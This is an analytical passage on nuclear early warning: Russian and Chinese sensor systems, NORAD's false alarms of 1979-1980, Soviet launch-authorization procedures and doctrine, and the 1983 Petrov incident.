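EKS satellites can apparently detect missiles against the Earth's surface, which should let them cover submarine launches as well as ICBM bases. Hendrickx describes a telescope with a wide and a narrow field of view and enough computing power to process much of the data on board. An unnamed Russian industry source told the news agency TASS that the system automatically predicts where warheads will land. Hendrickx doubts some of the official praise because the sensors probably use updated versions of camera tubes first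 designed in the 1980s. Shipler (2022) reports that Podvig was fairly confident the satellites could detect missiles against the Earth, but Theodore Postol, a physicist and weapons specialist, disagreed with him about the state of Russian satellite technology. A Russian deputy defense minister said in 2019 that EKS had detected 64 missile launches and 136 space launches, but its reliability can't be measured without knowing how many launches it missed.

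Russia has launched six EKS satellites, and four of them may have been working in January 2026, according to *Early warning*, a page on Podvig's website. Observers who track the orbits disagreed that winter about whether the satellites were still under proper control. Four satellites could cover all likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably require ten.

The radars have recovered more fully. Russia has built Voronezh radars from prefabricated parts, and according to Hendrickx, the enlarged network covers every likely direction of attack, which the Soviet Union never managed. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, had wrongly thought it safe to assume that Russia would never have a radar network able to give early warning of an attack. *Early warning* lists 11 Voronezh radars at eight sites as operational in 2026, along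 with four older radars. The number may be lower, because Ukrainian drones attacked the site at Armavir in May 2024 and appear to have damaged both of its radars.

### Why Soviet satellites added little decision time

A satellite that detects a launch within a minute gives leaders almost the whole flight time to decide only if they don't wait for radar to confirm the warning. If they do wait, the time they have left depends on when radar detects the missiles. In his 2006 article, Podvig argues that satellites gave Soviet and Russian leaders much less time because they had no radars close to American launch sites.

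He compared Russian attacks on American ICBM fields with American attacks on Moscow. In most cases, the United States would have confirmation from both satellites and radar 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might detect nothing until about 20 minutes before impact, and might not have confirmation until 15 to 17 minutes before, or even 10. If American submarines fired from close to Russia, only Russia's radars would provide warning, because its Oko satellites could not detect those launches.

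The contrast depends partly on where submarines patrol. Podvig assumed that Russian submarines stayed far from the American coast, and a closer one would cut American warning time too. Officials could use an unconfirmed satellite alert to join a call or take shelter while they waited for radar confirmation, but it would not give them more time to act on confirmed information.

Podvig wrote in 1994 that gaps in the radar network made the satellites even more important for detecting an attack. This is compatible with his later argument, because a satellite can fill a gap in detection without giving leaders more time after confirmation.

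Russia's sensors were weak in the 1990s, so some people proposed that the United States help repair them. In 1998, the two governments agreed to set up a joint center in Moscow for sharing warning data, but it had not opened when Podvig wrote in 2006. Supporters expected better sensors to prevent mistaken launches and, in a crisis, to reassure Russian leaders that no attack was under way. Podvig objected that officers had learned to distrust the old system, and that an upgrade might raise their confidence more than it raised the system's accuracy. He saw a similar danger in the United States, where operators might believe a false alarm because their equipment had a good reputation.

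His argument is strongest if leaders can exclude warning data from the launch decision altogether, as he recommended. If they intend to use the data, accuracy matters more, and a system that can reliably show that no missiles are coming is valuable in a crisis.

### China's warning sensors

China has developed its own infrared satellites and large phased-array radars. The US Defense Department's 2025 report to Congress on China's military says the satellites, called Huoyan-1 or TJS, can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert can reach a command center within three to four minutes. The department thinks the radars can probably confirm the satellite warning, and that the satellites and radars together would probably give Chinese leaders enough time to order a counterstrike before the first warhead exploded. These are American estimates, and China publishes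 little about the system.

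## How American command posts turn sensor data into an attack assessment

Satellites and radars detect objects and their paths, but people must judge whether the data indicate an attack. Around 1980, duty officers at four American command posts did this with the help of computers that combined the sensor data. A series of false alarms in 1979 and 1980 led Congress to investigate. Its reports, along with memoranda since declassified, describe the process in unusual detail.

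### Where the sensor data went

NORAD ran the main warning center, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The other three posts were Strategic Air Command (SAC) headquarters in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its backup in Maryland.

According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, the infrared satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars sent their data directly to all four posts. These sensors were meant to detect submarine-launched missiles, which could arrive soonest and destroy many of the command posts and ground radars. All other sensors, including the BMEWS radars that watched for ICBMs over the Arctic, sent data only to NORAD, whose computers analyzed it and sent the results to the other posts.

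Officers at SAC and the Pentagon therefore had two displays of any submarine-launched attack, one from the sensors and one from NORAD. For an ICBM attack, they could look at the satellite data themselves but depended on NORAD for the early radar data.

NORAD's computer system, called 427M, consisted of 84 computers running more than 10 million software instructions. One part did the missile warning calculations and another tracked objects in orbit. A third handled communications, receiving sensor reports and formatting and sending NORAD's messages. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, called the communications part the most critical because it controlled all traffic in and out.

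### Checking one sensor against another

Under dual phenomenology, the rule that two types of sensor must confirm an attack, officers looked for detections in a particular order. In a combined attack, the satellites should detect all the launches shortly after they occurred. PAVE PAWS should detect the submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and BMEWS the ICBMs several minutes later. A radar in North Dakota would detect the ICBMs near the end of their flight. If one sensor reported missiles and the next in the sequence detected nothing, officers had reason to doubt the report.

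They had to make such a check on October 3, 1979, when a falling rocket body caused the false alarm at the Mount Hebo radar. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the emergency call at 4 a.m. and described it later that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The radar predicted an impact 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. NORAD repeatedly reported high confidence in the system, and Odom wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The Pentagon duty officer considered bringing Brzezinski and the defense secretary into the call, but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

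In these calls, NORAD reported separate judgments on whether its equipment was working and whether North America was under attack. "High confidence in the system" referred only to the equipment. A working sensor can accurately report a harmless object. Odom mentioned that a few weeks earlier the North Dakota radar had reported a track with high confidence, and that the track was accurate, but the object was space debris.

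### Three levels of emergency call

When the data were ambiguous or threatening, the four posts held a telephone conference. The lowest level, a missile display conference, connected the duty officers. It ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat to North America. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and its participants could order first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would bring in the president and all other senior officials.

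These three levels leave out at least one kind of call, the NUCFLASH conference. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) includes it in its list, and Odom thought the duty officer should technically have started one in October 1979.

Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences over 18 months.

| Type of call | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
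| Missile display conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The posts held about seven missile display conferences a day. Most dealt with harmless launches, natural sources of infrared light, or changes to the sensors that might produce odd readings. A possible threat came up about every four days, and about one in 37 of those led to a threat assessment conference. Nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

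GAO lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on June 6, 1980, but the senators' count of four is probably correct. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that afternoon, places the alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference.

Only one of the four conferences involved real missiles. On the night of March 14, 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, included a launch whose possible impact points included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC changed its readiness two minutes before the conference call began, and the president's emergency command aircraft started rolling as the call opened. Odom wrote in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the call ended after five minutes, once the officers knew the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far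 east.

### The simulated attack of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, screens at several command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. NORAD had been testing its new computers with a simulated attack, and the test data entered the live warning system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a memorandum that Odom forwarded with a covering note, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

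By Brown's account, NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the warning was false. The computers automatically passed it to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the displays did not match. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars and satellites were working and had detected none. The officers judged the warning false less than six minutes after it began.

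By then, NORAD had launched ten fighters, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The president's emergency command aircraft, from which a president could direct a nuclear war, had also taken off, without the president or the defense secretary on board.

Accounts differ on how the nuclear forces responded. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces went to a higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert. Brown was writing within two weeks of the event and had the military's reports, but he was also defending the warning system to the president.

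The accounts disagree more seriously about NORAD's judgment. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* also gives eight minutes but says that NORAD then expressed confidence that no attack was under way. The second version fits the other evidence better. Brown reported a verdict of "spurious" within six minutes, and nobody called the missile attack conference that should have followed a finding that an attack was real. If the Archive's version is right, NORAD briefly reached the wrong conclusion after officers elsewhere had already seen that the sensors were blank.

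Investigators never established exactly how the test data got through. In a 1980 letter published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander wrote that four months of work had not reproduced the failure, and that the cause could have been human error, computer error or both. The Air Force later spent $16 million on a separate test center in Colorado Springs so that programmers could test software away from the live system.

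Before that center opened, NORAD relied on a rule against connecting the test computer without advance warning, and Brown told Carter that the rule had eliminated the possibility of a repeat. Test data still entered the live system as real on two consecutive days in March 1980. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) attributes one case to software at a new radar that mistook a simulated target for a real one. In the other, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Because of the advance warning, the people involved knew that tests were in progress and recognized both errors immediately, so no forces reacted.

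### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC officers called NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. The SAC duty controller still ordered the alert crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, since an attack could destroy any bomber that was slow to leave the ground. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard.

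Soon afterward, SAC's display showed Soviet ICBMs, and then the Pentagon's showed submarine-launched missiles. At Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, the president's emergency command aircraft taxied into position for takeoff and waited, according to a fact sheet published by the National Security Archive.

Officers at all the posts decided within minutes that the data were false. The displays fed directly by the sensors showed no missiles. The numbers on NORAD's circuit differed from post to post and didn't follow any pattern that an attack would produce.

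The Pentagon duty officer held a missile display conference while the posts looked for the source. He then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. This higher-level conference triggered further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for takeoff. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a military talking paper, also records that the Atlantic command wrongly reported signs of submarine-launched missiles. The incident lasted about 30 minutes.

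NORAD's main computer had analyzed the sensor data correctly. The fault was in a multiplexer, a device that put the results into messages for the other posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously to check that the lines were open, in the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip in the multiplexer failed and randomly changed some zeros to 2s, so a message reporting 000 missiles could arrive as 002 or 200.

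The same device had produced a six-second error on May 28, which officers dismissed at once. After June 3, programmers added software to detect a repeat of the error. NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile reports returned on June 6. SAC crews started their engines again. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter, says that the new software did not immediately identify the error. It also says that the suspected chip had not failed again in testing, although engineers eventually concluded that it was the cause.

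A well-known story about the 1979 alarm may describe the one in June 1980. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. on November 9, 1979, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone the president when Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems showed no launches. The hour and the figure of 2,200 fit the June 3 alarm better, but Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits the November alarm.

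### What NORAD and SAC changed

Before June 1980, NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending to the other posts. NORAD added a screen that displayed outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded whenever one reported missiles. Its commander in chief began to release all warning messages. NORAD also replaced the blank attack warnings it had used to test the lines with ordinary communications test messages, so a stray digit could no longer turn a test into a report of missiles.

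Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check. The sending computer calculates a short code from the contents of a message and attaches it, and the receiving computer repeats the calculation. If the codes differ, the message changed on the way. To catch a fault like the one in June, the sender has to attach the code before the message reaches the multiplexer, because a code calculated afterward would match the false number.

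SAC also changed its rules. Its duty officer had been instructed to alert the bomber force on any indication of a missile attack. Under the new rules, he usually had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data first. This would delay the alert in a real attack, but it prevented an error on a single circuit from sending crews to their planes.

GAO found deeper problems in the computers. In 1970, the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had ordered NORAD to use the military's standard command computers, which were not designed to process a constant stream of live data. NORAD spent nearly $3 million a year, almost a quarter of its software resources, making the standard programs do this, and it postponed 49 missile warning requirements because the machines lacked capacity. Eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD, shared the work. The system was five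 years late, and its computers lacked an uninterruptible power supply.

Hart and Goldwater put much of the blame for outdated equipment on federal purchasing rules, which they said treated warning computers like payroll computers. GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused either the delays or the false alarms. It attributed the alarms to faulty procedures and to missing software checks on outgoing messages. GAO's explanation of the alarms is more convincing, because a newer computer could have sent the same false numbers if nobody checked the message after the multiplexer had assembled it.

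### How well the officers did

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. They wrote that the electronics had produced false information, but "the human part correctly evaluated it". In *False Missile Alerts* (1980), Brown went further and told Carter that there was no chance of anyone taking an irreversible step based on ambiguous computer data.

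The officers rejected every false alarm because the sensors had direct lines to their posts, which let them check each warning. The 1979 test resembled a real attack closely enough that officers could not immediately recognize it as false from its pattern, and the blank sensor displays were the best evidence that there was no attack. If NORAD had been the only source of data, officers at SAC and the Pentagon would have had little to compare with its report.

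Some of the reactions also came before officers had judged the warning. Brown wrote that SAC alerted its crews within the first two minutes and that officers recognized the error within two to three. Starting engines is easy to reverse, and SAC had gone much further in the 1950s and 1960s by keeping armed bombers in the air. But another country might notice such preparations. After the 1979 alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked the Pentagon whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, an official would not rule it out.

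Hart and Goldwater described "an air of confusion" after the posts decided that the June data were false. They asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that arrived just after a burst of false data. No attack followed, so the alarms did not test this. An officer who has just traced one report of missiles to a computer fault might well be slow to believe the next one.

The political scientist Scott Sagan objected that the alarms came at fortunate moments. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officers might have reacted more strongly if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a crisis in relations with Moscow. The first possibility is plausible, since the Soviet exercise in March 1980 led to a threat assessment conference by itself.

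In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written days after the June alarms, Odom argued for forces and communications that could survive a large attack, so that the country would not have to depend on better judgment under such pressure. A president could then respond at a time of the country's choosing and "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

### How much a second sensor helps

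A simple calculation shows why officers should doubt even a confirmed alarm. It uses the real count of 147 possible threats in the 547 days from January 1979 through June 1980, but the other numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose that the chance of a Soviet attack on any day was one in a million, and that a real attack would always set off an alarm. The expected number of attacks in 547 days would be 547 × 0.000001, or 0.000547. The chance that a given alarm is real would then be

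real attacks / (real attacks + false alarms) = 0.000547 / (0.000547 + 147)

which is about 1 in 270,000.

Suppose a second sensor always detects a real attack, wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000, and makes errors independently of the first. The expected number of false alarms then falls from 147 to 0.147, or about one every ten years. A confirmed alarm is 1,000 times more likely to be real than an alarm from the first sensor alone, but the chance that it is real is still only about 1 in 270.

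The chance that a confirmed alarm is real depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If officials in a severe crisis put the daily chance of an attack at one in 1,000, a confirmed alarm would have a 79 percent chance of being real. Analysts therefore have good reason to consider the international situation, but a false alarm is also most convincing in a crisis, when a mistaken response is most likely to start a war.

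The example unrealistically treats all 147 alarms alike. A report of hundreds of missiles is much rarer than an ambiguous spot of infrared light, and officers should take it more seriously. The assumption that errors are independent is a bigger weakness. In June 1980, the satellites and radars all correctly detected nothing, but a chip failed in the multiplexer that handled their reports after NORAD had combined them, and this changed the message. A third or fourth type of sensor feeding the same multiplexer would not have helped.

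Shared equipment can easily become the main source of convincing false alarms. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment might send false information two or three times a year, though nobody had kept records. At that rate, there would be about 3 to 4.5 such errors in 547 days. If only one in ten looked like a confirmed attack, the expected number of convincing false alarms would be 0.3 to 0.45, two to three times the 0.147 expected from independent sensor errors.

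A separate data path was the useful safeguard in June 1980 because it let officers at SAC and the Pentagon compare NORAD's messages with displays of satellite and PAVE PAWS data that had not passed through the faulty device. It protected less well against a false report of ICBMs, because BMEWS data reached those command posts only through NORAD.

### Attack assessment today

The basic organization of 1980 remains. NORAD still assesses attacks on North America, and US Strategic Command, which took over from SAC in 1992, directs the nuclear forces. Hart and Goldwater had recommended this separation because both tasks would have to be done in the same few minutes of extreme pressure, and they thought the people working out a response should not also be deciding whether the attack was real.

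If a sensor system releases a warning message automatically, as the 2011 instruction allowed, the first human check may come at a command center. Officers there need to know whether the sensors and communications are working and whether separate sources agree. Software can help with both, but people still interpret the results.

People also judge the intent behind an attack. A single missile's track may show where it will land, but not whether a government ordered the launch, an officer acted alone or a test went wrong. Analysts have to use intelligence and the political situation to choose among these explanations. Senior officers decide whether the evidence justifies moving aircraft or bringing the president into the call.

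## How the Soviet and Russian system ties the warning signal to the launch order

Once American officers believe a warning, they call the president, who can order a launch immediately. The Soviet system had an extra stage, in which leaders could respond to a warning by connecting the launch network so that it could carry an order, and decide later whether to send one.

Outsiders know about this arrangement mainly from a few retired officers and officials, and from Podvig, who has studied the system since the 1990s. His most recent reconstruction, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), differs in important ways from *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book he edited in 2001.

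### How an alarm reaches the leaders

When a satellite picks up what looks like a launch, software at a control center grades the alarm by size. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012) describes a photograph of operators' screens at the center near Komsomolsk-on-Amur, in the Russian far east, which have the grades "single target", "group of targets" and "massive launch". Separate lights indicate interference or a false alarm. The display linked to the central command center instead has three digits for missiles detected in each sector and only one for missiles confirmed. It also has a light marked "imitation", apparently for training data, and another for real operation. Podvig pointed out that an operator would face an awkward decision if neither light came on.

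The designers wanted operators to have little influence on the threat level. Ryabikhin (2019) writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that the first satellite system was meant to have a visual channel so that an operator could help evaluate the data, but that the designers later removed it. They argued that highly qualified specialists had written the algorithm and kept testing it, while operators had less training and might be upset or tired. An operator can still use a separate line to argue that a warning is wrong, but the computer sets the threat level.

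The alarm then goes to the command center of the early-warning army, to that of the Air Defense Forces, and finally to the General Staff, which directs the armed forces. Officers at each level can check it. Podvig considers it likely, but not certain, that if the number of apparent missiles exceeds a set minimum, the system sends the alarm directly to the top leaders while the officers are still checking. This would save time in a real attack, but leaders would hear about the most frightening alarms before anyone had confirmed them.

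Several pieces of equipment connect the leaders to the warning and to each other.

| Name | What it is | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Krokus | Terminals for the highest-ranking officers | Showing the apparent size of an attack and where the warheads would land |
| Kavkaz | A secure network for the political and military leadership | Holding the emergency conference call |
| Cheget | A portable terminal, the "nuclear briefcase" | Authorizing the use of nuclear weapons |
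| Kazbek | The wider command system, which Kavkaz plugs into | Linking the leaders with everyone who controls the nuclear forces |

If the General Staff's duty officer considers the alarm valid, he calls the leaders over Kavkaz. Podvig believes the call has to include the president (in Soviet times, the general secretary), the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. Each has a Cheget terminal, which they use to send the preliminary command if they agree to act.

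### What the preliminary command does

In peacetime, the launch network physically cannot carry out a launch order. The preliminary command connects its links so that the order and the unlocking codes can pass. It also gives a reserve command post conditional permission to order a launch, in case the leaders die. The conditions include nuclear explosions on the country's territory and loss of contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

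Because the command does not itself launch missiles, leaders could issue it on weaker evidence than they would want for a launch. In a crisis, they could issue it before any alarm, according to the 2001 book.

The launch order is a separate decision. In Podvig's account, the General Staff would first wait for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions. Even then, the leaders could choose not to respond. Gennady Khromov, the former Military Industrial Commission official whose notes Podvig published, told him that Soviet leaders might have left a single missile, or even a single explosion, unanswered because it would probably have been an accident.

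This sequence removes some of the pressure from the leaders' first decision. They still have to make it within the missiles' flight time, but a mistake would connect the network without launching any missiles. The disadvantage is that a real attack would destroy part of the Soviet force before the leaders gave the launch order.

### Who had to agree

Accounts differ on who could authorize a launch. In the 2001 book, only the supreme commander (the general secretary or president) could issue the preliminary command, and the other two leaders advised him. In Podvig's 2025 paper, the participants in the call reach agreement. Ryabikhin says the system needs codes from at least two of the three Chegets. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the General Staff has direct access to the codes and could launch an attack without the politicians' permission.

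*Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates rare testimony about the attempted coup of August 1991, which Russian prosecutors collected from the officers who looked after Mikhail Gorbachev's Cheget. At 4:32 p.m. on August 18, the plotters cut communications at his vacation house in Crimea. The officers on duty had one working radio telephone, and within an hour the exchange at the other end stopped answering. The next day they flew to Moscow with the terminal, whose memory had been erased.

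Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who commanded the unit responsible for the president's terminal, testified that disconnecting it disabled the whole command system. The defense minister and the chief of the General Staff, who supported the coup, had their own Chegets, but operators in Moscow deactivated them. The head of the Military Industrial Commission nevertheless said that the General Staff could have launched a retaliatory strike without the president.

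These statements are compatible if Boldyrev meant the normal procedure and the other official meant a backup. Boldyrev's evidence is harder to reconcile with Ryabikhin's rule. If any two terminals had been enough in 1991, the two military leaders could have authorized a launch on their own, at least until the operators intervened. Either the rule changed later or Ryabikhin simplified it.

### The "missile attack" interlock

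The 2001 book describes another restriction, under which the supreme commander could send the launch order and codes only after the warning system had transmitted a "missile attack" signal. This signal normally required satellites to detect the launches and radars to confirm them. Because the satellites did not cover every launch area, radar data alone could also produce the signal, though the radars might then have to track the missiles for longer and meet stricter criteria.

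If a general secretary became convinced in a crisis that the United States was about to attack, and wanted to fire first, the warning system would not produce the signal because no American missiles would be in the air. Without the signal, he could not send the order. He and the defense minister would have to tell staff at the central command post to generate it by hand. According to the book, this design made a mistaken launch less likely and allowed the military leadership to stop a supreme commander from starting a nuclear war alone.

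The interlock uses automation to restrain the leader. A computer's output could block a launch order, but after the signal arrived, people still had to decide whether to launch. An American president, by contrast, can order a strike without a warning signal.

The protection was weakest against a convincing false alarm, which would supply the missing signal. It also depended on the command post staff, who could generate a signal by hand if they were willing to obey. Podvig's 2025 paper describes the preliminary command in detail but does not mention the interlock, so there is less evidence for the interlock than for the command.

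### Whether the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning

The two accounts differ most over when the leaders would have given the launch order. The 2001 book describes launch on warning as a main option in Soviet doctrine and says a large program to make it possible dates to the 1970s. In his 2025 paper, Podvig writes that the Soviet Union considered launch on warning but rejected it as the primary option, choosing instead to ride out an attack and retaliate with the forces that survived.

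That choice came out of a dispute in the late 1960s between missile design bureaus over how their missiles would be used in a war. The dispute became known as the "small civil war", and the government set up a high-level commission to settle it. The commission recommended retaliation after an attack, which meant putting missiles in hardened silos and building a command system that could work during a nuclear war. The designers of that system aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

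Podvig gives several reasons for rejecting launch on warning. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and Soviet radars gave too little warning. The Soviet Union also planned to hit a fairly small set of targets, so it could lose most of its missiles and still hit them. One Soviet document includes the assumption that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

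In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union began preparing for launch from under attack. Its engineers hardened new missiles so they could take off after explosions at neighboring silos. Khromov said this program, especially the electronics, cost as much as building the hardened silos of the early 1970s.

Khromov also corrected the 2001 book by hand in a copy of the Russian edition. According to one of his notes, described in *Does Russia have a launch-on-warning posture?* (2019), leaders would use the time between detection and the first impact to decide on a response and prepare it, but could send the order only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig acknowledged that the American debate had heavily influenced the book's terminology.

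Podvig's view of launch on warning changed. In his 1994 article, he called it an important part of both countries' policies. A decade later, in *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2004) wrote that the Soviet military had tried and failed to achieve the capability. He thought launch on warning would have become the main option only in a serious crisis, when other information supported the warning. By 2019, he was writing that nobody would have launched on an alarm alone.

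Other specialists disagree. The Federation of American Scientists says that Soviet command was built on launch on warning and that the posture survived the Soviet collapse. The Carnegie Moscow Center (2015) saw no reason to think that Russia or the United States had dropped the option. Some of this disagreement may come from the translation of *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, Khromov's term for launch from under attack. An American interviewer translated it as "retaliatory meeting strikes" in notes of a 1993 interview published by the National Security Archive, and that phrase could mean either launch on warning or launch from under attack.

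The evidence on both sides is thin. According to a note in the 2001 book, there is almost no information about the Russian command system, and the chapter relies on a few unclassified works, chiefly one by Blair. Podvig's 2025 paper depends heavily on Khromov and on a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear communications. Both men were in a good position to know, and they agree that a launch order would follow nuclear explosions. But they were describing a system from their own careers, and no published order or regulation confirms what they said.

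Khromov's note also leaves unclear whether the wait for explosions was a rule that leaders had agreed to follow or a lock in the equipment that they could not bypass. Podvig writes that the system technically allowed a true launch on warning, which suggests it was a rule. Leaders could not skip the preliminary command, but they might have been able to send the launch order soon after it. The testimony is therefore evidence that the Soviet Union planned to wait for explosions, but not that it was unable to launch sooner.

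### Russian doctrine in 2020 and 2024

Russia's published policy has moved closer to launch on warning. Its 2014 military doctrine, as Ryabikhin quotes it, allowed nuclear use in response to an attack with weapons of mass destruction, or to a conventional attack that threatened the state's existence. A 2020 policy document on nuclear deterrence added another ground for nuclear use, the "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" against Russia or its allies. The 2024 version also covers reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles and other weapons, and does not explicitly require the incoming weapons to be nuclear.

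Podvig reads this language as a clear sign that Russia might launch on sensor data alone. He doubts that it proves a change in procedure, because the government may have wanted to make an attacker less certain of the outcome. The geography that discouraged the Soviet Union from launching on warning also hasn't changed. The documents set out when Russia may use nuclear weapons, so leaders could receive reliable data and still wait for an explosion.

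This caution is reasonable, but it assumes that today's procedures resemble Soviet ones. Podvig wrote in 2019 that "we don't really know" whether Russia has a launch-on-warning option. In 2025 he was more definite that Russia has the technical capability, and said that false alarms would become more dangerous if Russia moved to rely on it.

### False alarms in the 1970s

At least three errors in the 1970s tested parts of the Soviet system. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction triggered an automatic order for the command centers of the Strategic Rocket Forces to go on combat alert. Only one of about 30 centers obeyed. Officers at the others recognized the order as a mistake.

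On January 13, 1978, a senior party official visited a radar site in the Soviet far east. The unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode to show how it worked, without telling his superiors. The computer reported a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command center, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command center canceled the alarm about seven minutes before the predicted impact. In March 1979, the system processed an American missile trajectory used for calibration as if it were real. Neither alarm led anyone to start the launch procedure.

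These alarms resemble the one at NORAD in November 1979. According to Podvig's 2004 memo, American officers relied on satellite data to reject that false alarm, while in similar Soviet incidents it was mainly operators' doubts about the data that prevented escalation.

### The alarm of September 26, 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the satellite control center at Serpukhov-15, south of Moscow, shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983. Relations with the United States were very tense. The United States was planning to deploy new Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

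According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), Petrov was deputy head of the department that worked on the system's algorithms, and he took regular 12-hour shifts at the center to stay familiar with how the system performed. The satellite network had entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.

The computer first reported one missile launched from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, which raised the alarm to "missile attack". *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) gives the total as five. The system automatically sent the alarm to the early-warning army, and the alarm apparently reached the General Staff.

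Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. The picture from the satellite's sensors did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported to the army command center that he considered the alarm false. He later explained that a surprise attack seemed unlikely even at a tense time, and that the United States would not start a war with a handful of missiles. He also knew that the new system gave false alarms.

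Accounts differ on the role of radar. Shipler writes that radar provided a check on the satellites that night, and Physics Today also reports that ground radars showed nothing. Podvig's 2025 account mentions only the visual check, and he has argued that radar warning comes too late to be a useful check on satellite data. Timing may explain the difference. Radars could not have helped Petrov in the first few minutes, but they should have detected real missiles well before impact, so the lack of radar detections could later have reassured him and the officers above him.

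An investigative commission reported to the defense minister. It apparently found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. The minister then had what a semi-official history calls a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer.

### Whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war

According to popular accounts such as NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World*, Petrov's decision may have kept a computer error from starting a nuclear war. He prevented a war only if his superiors would have accepted a satellite report of five missiles and Soviet leaders would have ordered a launch before anything exploded.

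Podvig rejects this version in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022). Petrov did not decide what the country would do, and at least three levels of command above him would have assessed the alarm. Podvig wrote then that one of them would certainly have recognized it as false, but in 2025 he called this only likely. If none of them had recognized it, he thinks the General Staff and the political leaders would at most have issued the preliminary command.

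The plan to wait for explosions is the strongest support for this view, because a false alarm would have produced no explosions to confirm an attack. If the interlock worked as the 2001 book describes, the satellite data would also have needed confirmation from radars, which had no missiles to detect. The 1978 alarm also supports this view, because officers at a higher command center canceled it after it had reached the General Staff.

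Podvig's argument still depends on leaders following the plan under great stress, and he concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. A preliminary command could also have been dangerous. According to the 2001 book, an opponent may see a move to high alert as a sign of willingness to strike, but the few Soviet nuclear alerts were limited and American intelligence did not detect them.

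Petrov probably stopped a false alarm that someone else would have caught later, rather than a launch, and he may have spared the leaders a decision about the preliminary command. This barely diminishes his achievement, because he could not know how his superiors would react, and he had to contradict a computer whose designers trusted it more than they trusted its operators. His success is weaker evidence against the designers' view than it first appears, because they were comparing expert programmers with less skilled operators, and Petrov was himself an expert on the software.

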